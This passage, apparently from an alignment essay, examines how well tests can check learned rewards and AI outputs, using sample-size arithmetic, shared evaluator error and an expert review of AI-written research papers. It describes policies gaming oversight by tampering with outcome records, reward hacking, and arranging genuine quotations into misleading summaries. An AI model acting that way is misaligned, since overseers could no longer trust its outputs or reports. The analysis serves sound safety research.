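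However, outcomes also have other causes. Purchases may rise because of a promotion, for example, so Huyen recommends A/B testing, in which a company randomly assigns customers to one of two versions of a system and compares the results. This works for a shop with millions of visitors but is much harder for a company that makes one large acquisition every few years.

A test can require a lot of data even when outcomes are clear. For example, two models might make yes-or-no forecasts about different questions, with one right 60% of the time and the other 65%. A tester would need nearly 1,500 forecasts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the forecasts concern events a year away, the tester must also wait a year for the result, and the developer may have replaced both models by then.

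Rare failures are even harder to test for. If a policy causes a serious accident once in 10,000 uses, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 uses will pass without one. It takes about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem. The tester learns of it only when the accident happens, which is too late if the failure can't be undone. A developer can let a chess program lose a thousand games to find its faults, but can't let a system sabotage a power station to find out whether it would.

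A person or instrument also has to record the outcome. A policy that can put a photograph in front of the camera, or edit the accounts, can produce a good record without a good result. The helicopter's position sensors were a trustworthy standard partly because its controller could not alter them.

### How much a shared limit matters

Outside these exceptions, evaluators still have to judge outputs for many tasks, and every test used on those tasks has some of the evaluators' limits. Some tests may still be stronger than others, and using two may be better than using one.

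Suppose two tests each miss 20% of faulty reward models. Out of 1,000 faulty models, the first test misses 200. If the tests' errors are independent, the second test misses 20% of those 200, so 40 models (4% of the total) get past both. If their errors coincide completely, the second test misses the same 200, so 20% get past both.

The reply's conclusion is compatible with either figure, because inheriting a limit can mean sharing some errors or all of them. In a more realistic case between the two, the evaluators cannot see 10% of the faults in any form, perhaps because nobody on the team understands the subject well enough. Each test also independently misses one ninth of the remaining faults, so each test alone again misses 20% of all faults.

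| Tests used | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| One | 20% |
| Two | 11.1% |
| Three | 10.1% |
| Any larger number | More than 10% |

The second test catches nearly half of what the first one missed, and the third catches very little. The limit the tests share sets a minimum miss rate, and extra tests are worth running until the miss rate gets close to that minimum. The reply is correct that the minimum exists, but incorrect if it means that a single test already reaches it.

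This also weakens the reply as a defence of behavioural testing, because a different kind of test can catch faults that another round of reading would miss. The exception is a test that relies on labels the same people gave in the same way.

### Experts who know the question

How high the floor is depends on how well the best available people can judge the work, and they can still judge it well on some advanced tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, so it couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000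 of credit for using the model, and time on rented processors.

The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as they would a conference submission. They scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. A repeat of one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

The reviewers' criticisms went well beyond style. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signals existed there. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a huge leap. The other reviewer, David Africa, thought the agent had made many of the choices in the paper on personas after seeing the results. An ordinary reader could miss both problems, because seeing them requires some idea of what else the agent might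 have tried. Nguyen and Africa had that knowledge from spending months on the same questions.

Ordinary reviewers are less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

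AI reviewers also did fairly well, with some limits. The agent could ask a copy of itself to review its drafts, and the copy never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

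The same caution applies to the human experts, since they never had to recognise a good paper by an AI system. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The study can't measure how often such experts are right, because it had only two papers and no objective answer to check their judgments against.

The agents also weren't trying to fool anyone. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents usually dropped attractive claims that their own experiments failed to support. A policy trained for months on these reviewers' approval would be a harder test. The study therefore shows that experts can reject weak research on a question they know well, but not whether they could still do so if training had optimised the research to impress them.

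### Which tasks fall on which side

Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much of the quality of an output people can check without judging the output itself.

| Task | Check that doesn't require judging the output | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Writing a program to a specification | Running it on tests | Whether the tests cover what matters |
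| Forecasting a clear event | Waiting for the event | Whether the delay is acceptable |
| Summarising a long report | Looking up figures and quotations | What the summary should have included |
| Answering an open research question | Rerunning the experiments | Whether the conclusions follow and matter |
| Deciding whether evidence about one AI model applies to another | None | Everything |

For most of what people care about in proofs, programs and short-term forecasts, a test can avoid the evaluator's limits. A developer can test a learned reward against a standard that would stay the same even if the evaluators became less competent. Both sides of the dispute can use this standard, either as a trustworthy measure of success when testing a policy's performance or as a source of labels that don't depend on approval when testing the reward's fidelity.

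The reply holds for contested questions about other AI systems, where experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence and no outcome will settle the matter in time. Open research is nearly as hard to judge, although people who know the question well can still catch poor work.

A program can check only part of a long summary, which makes training difficult. Suppose a developer rewards a model partly for quotations that a program can find in the original report, and partly for an evaluator's opinion of the whole summary. The model will soon learn to quote accurately, and after that it can gain more reward only by raising the evaluator's opinion, which nobody has checked. It might learn to choose better material, or to arrange genuine quotations so that a misleading summary looks well supported.
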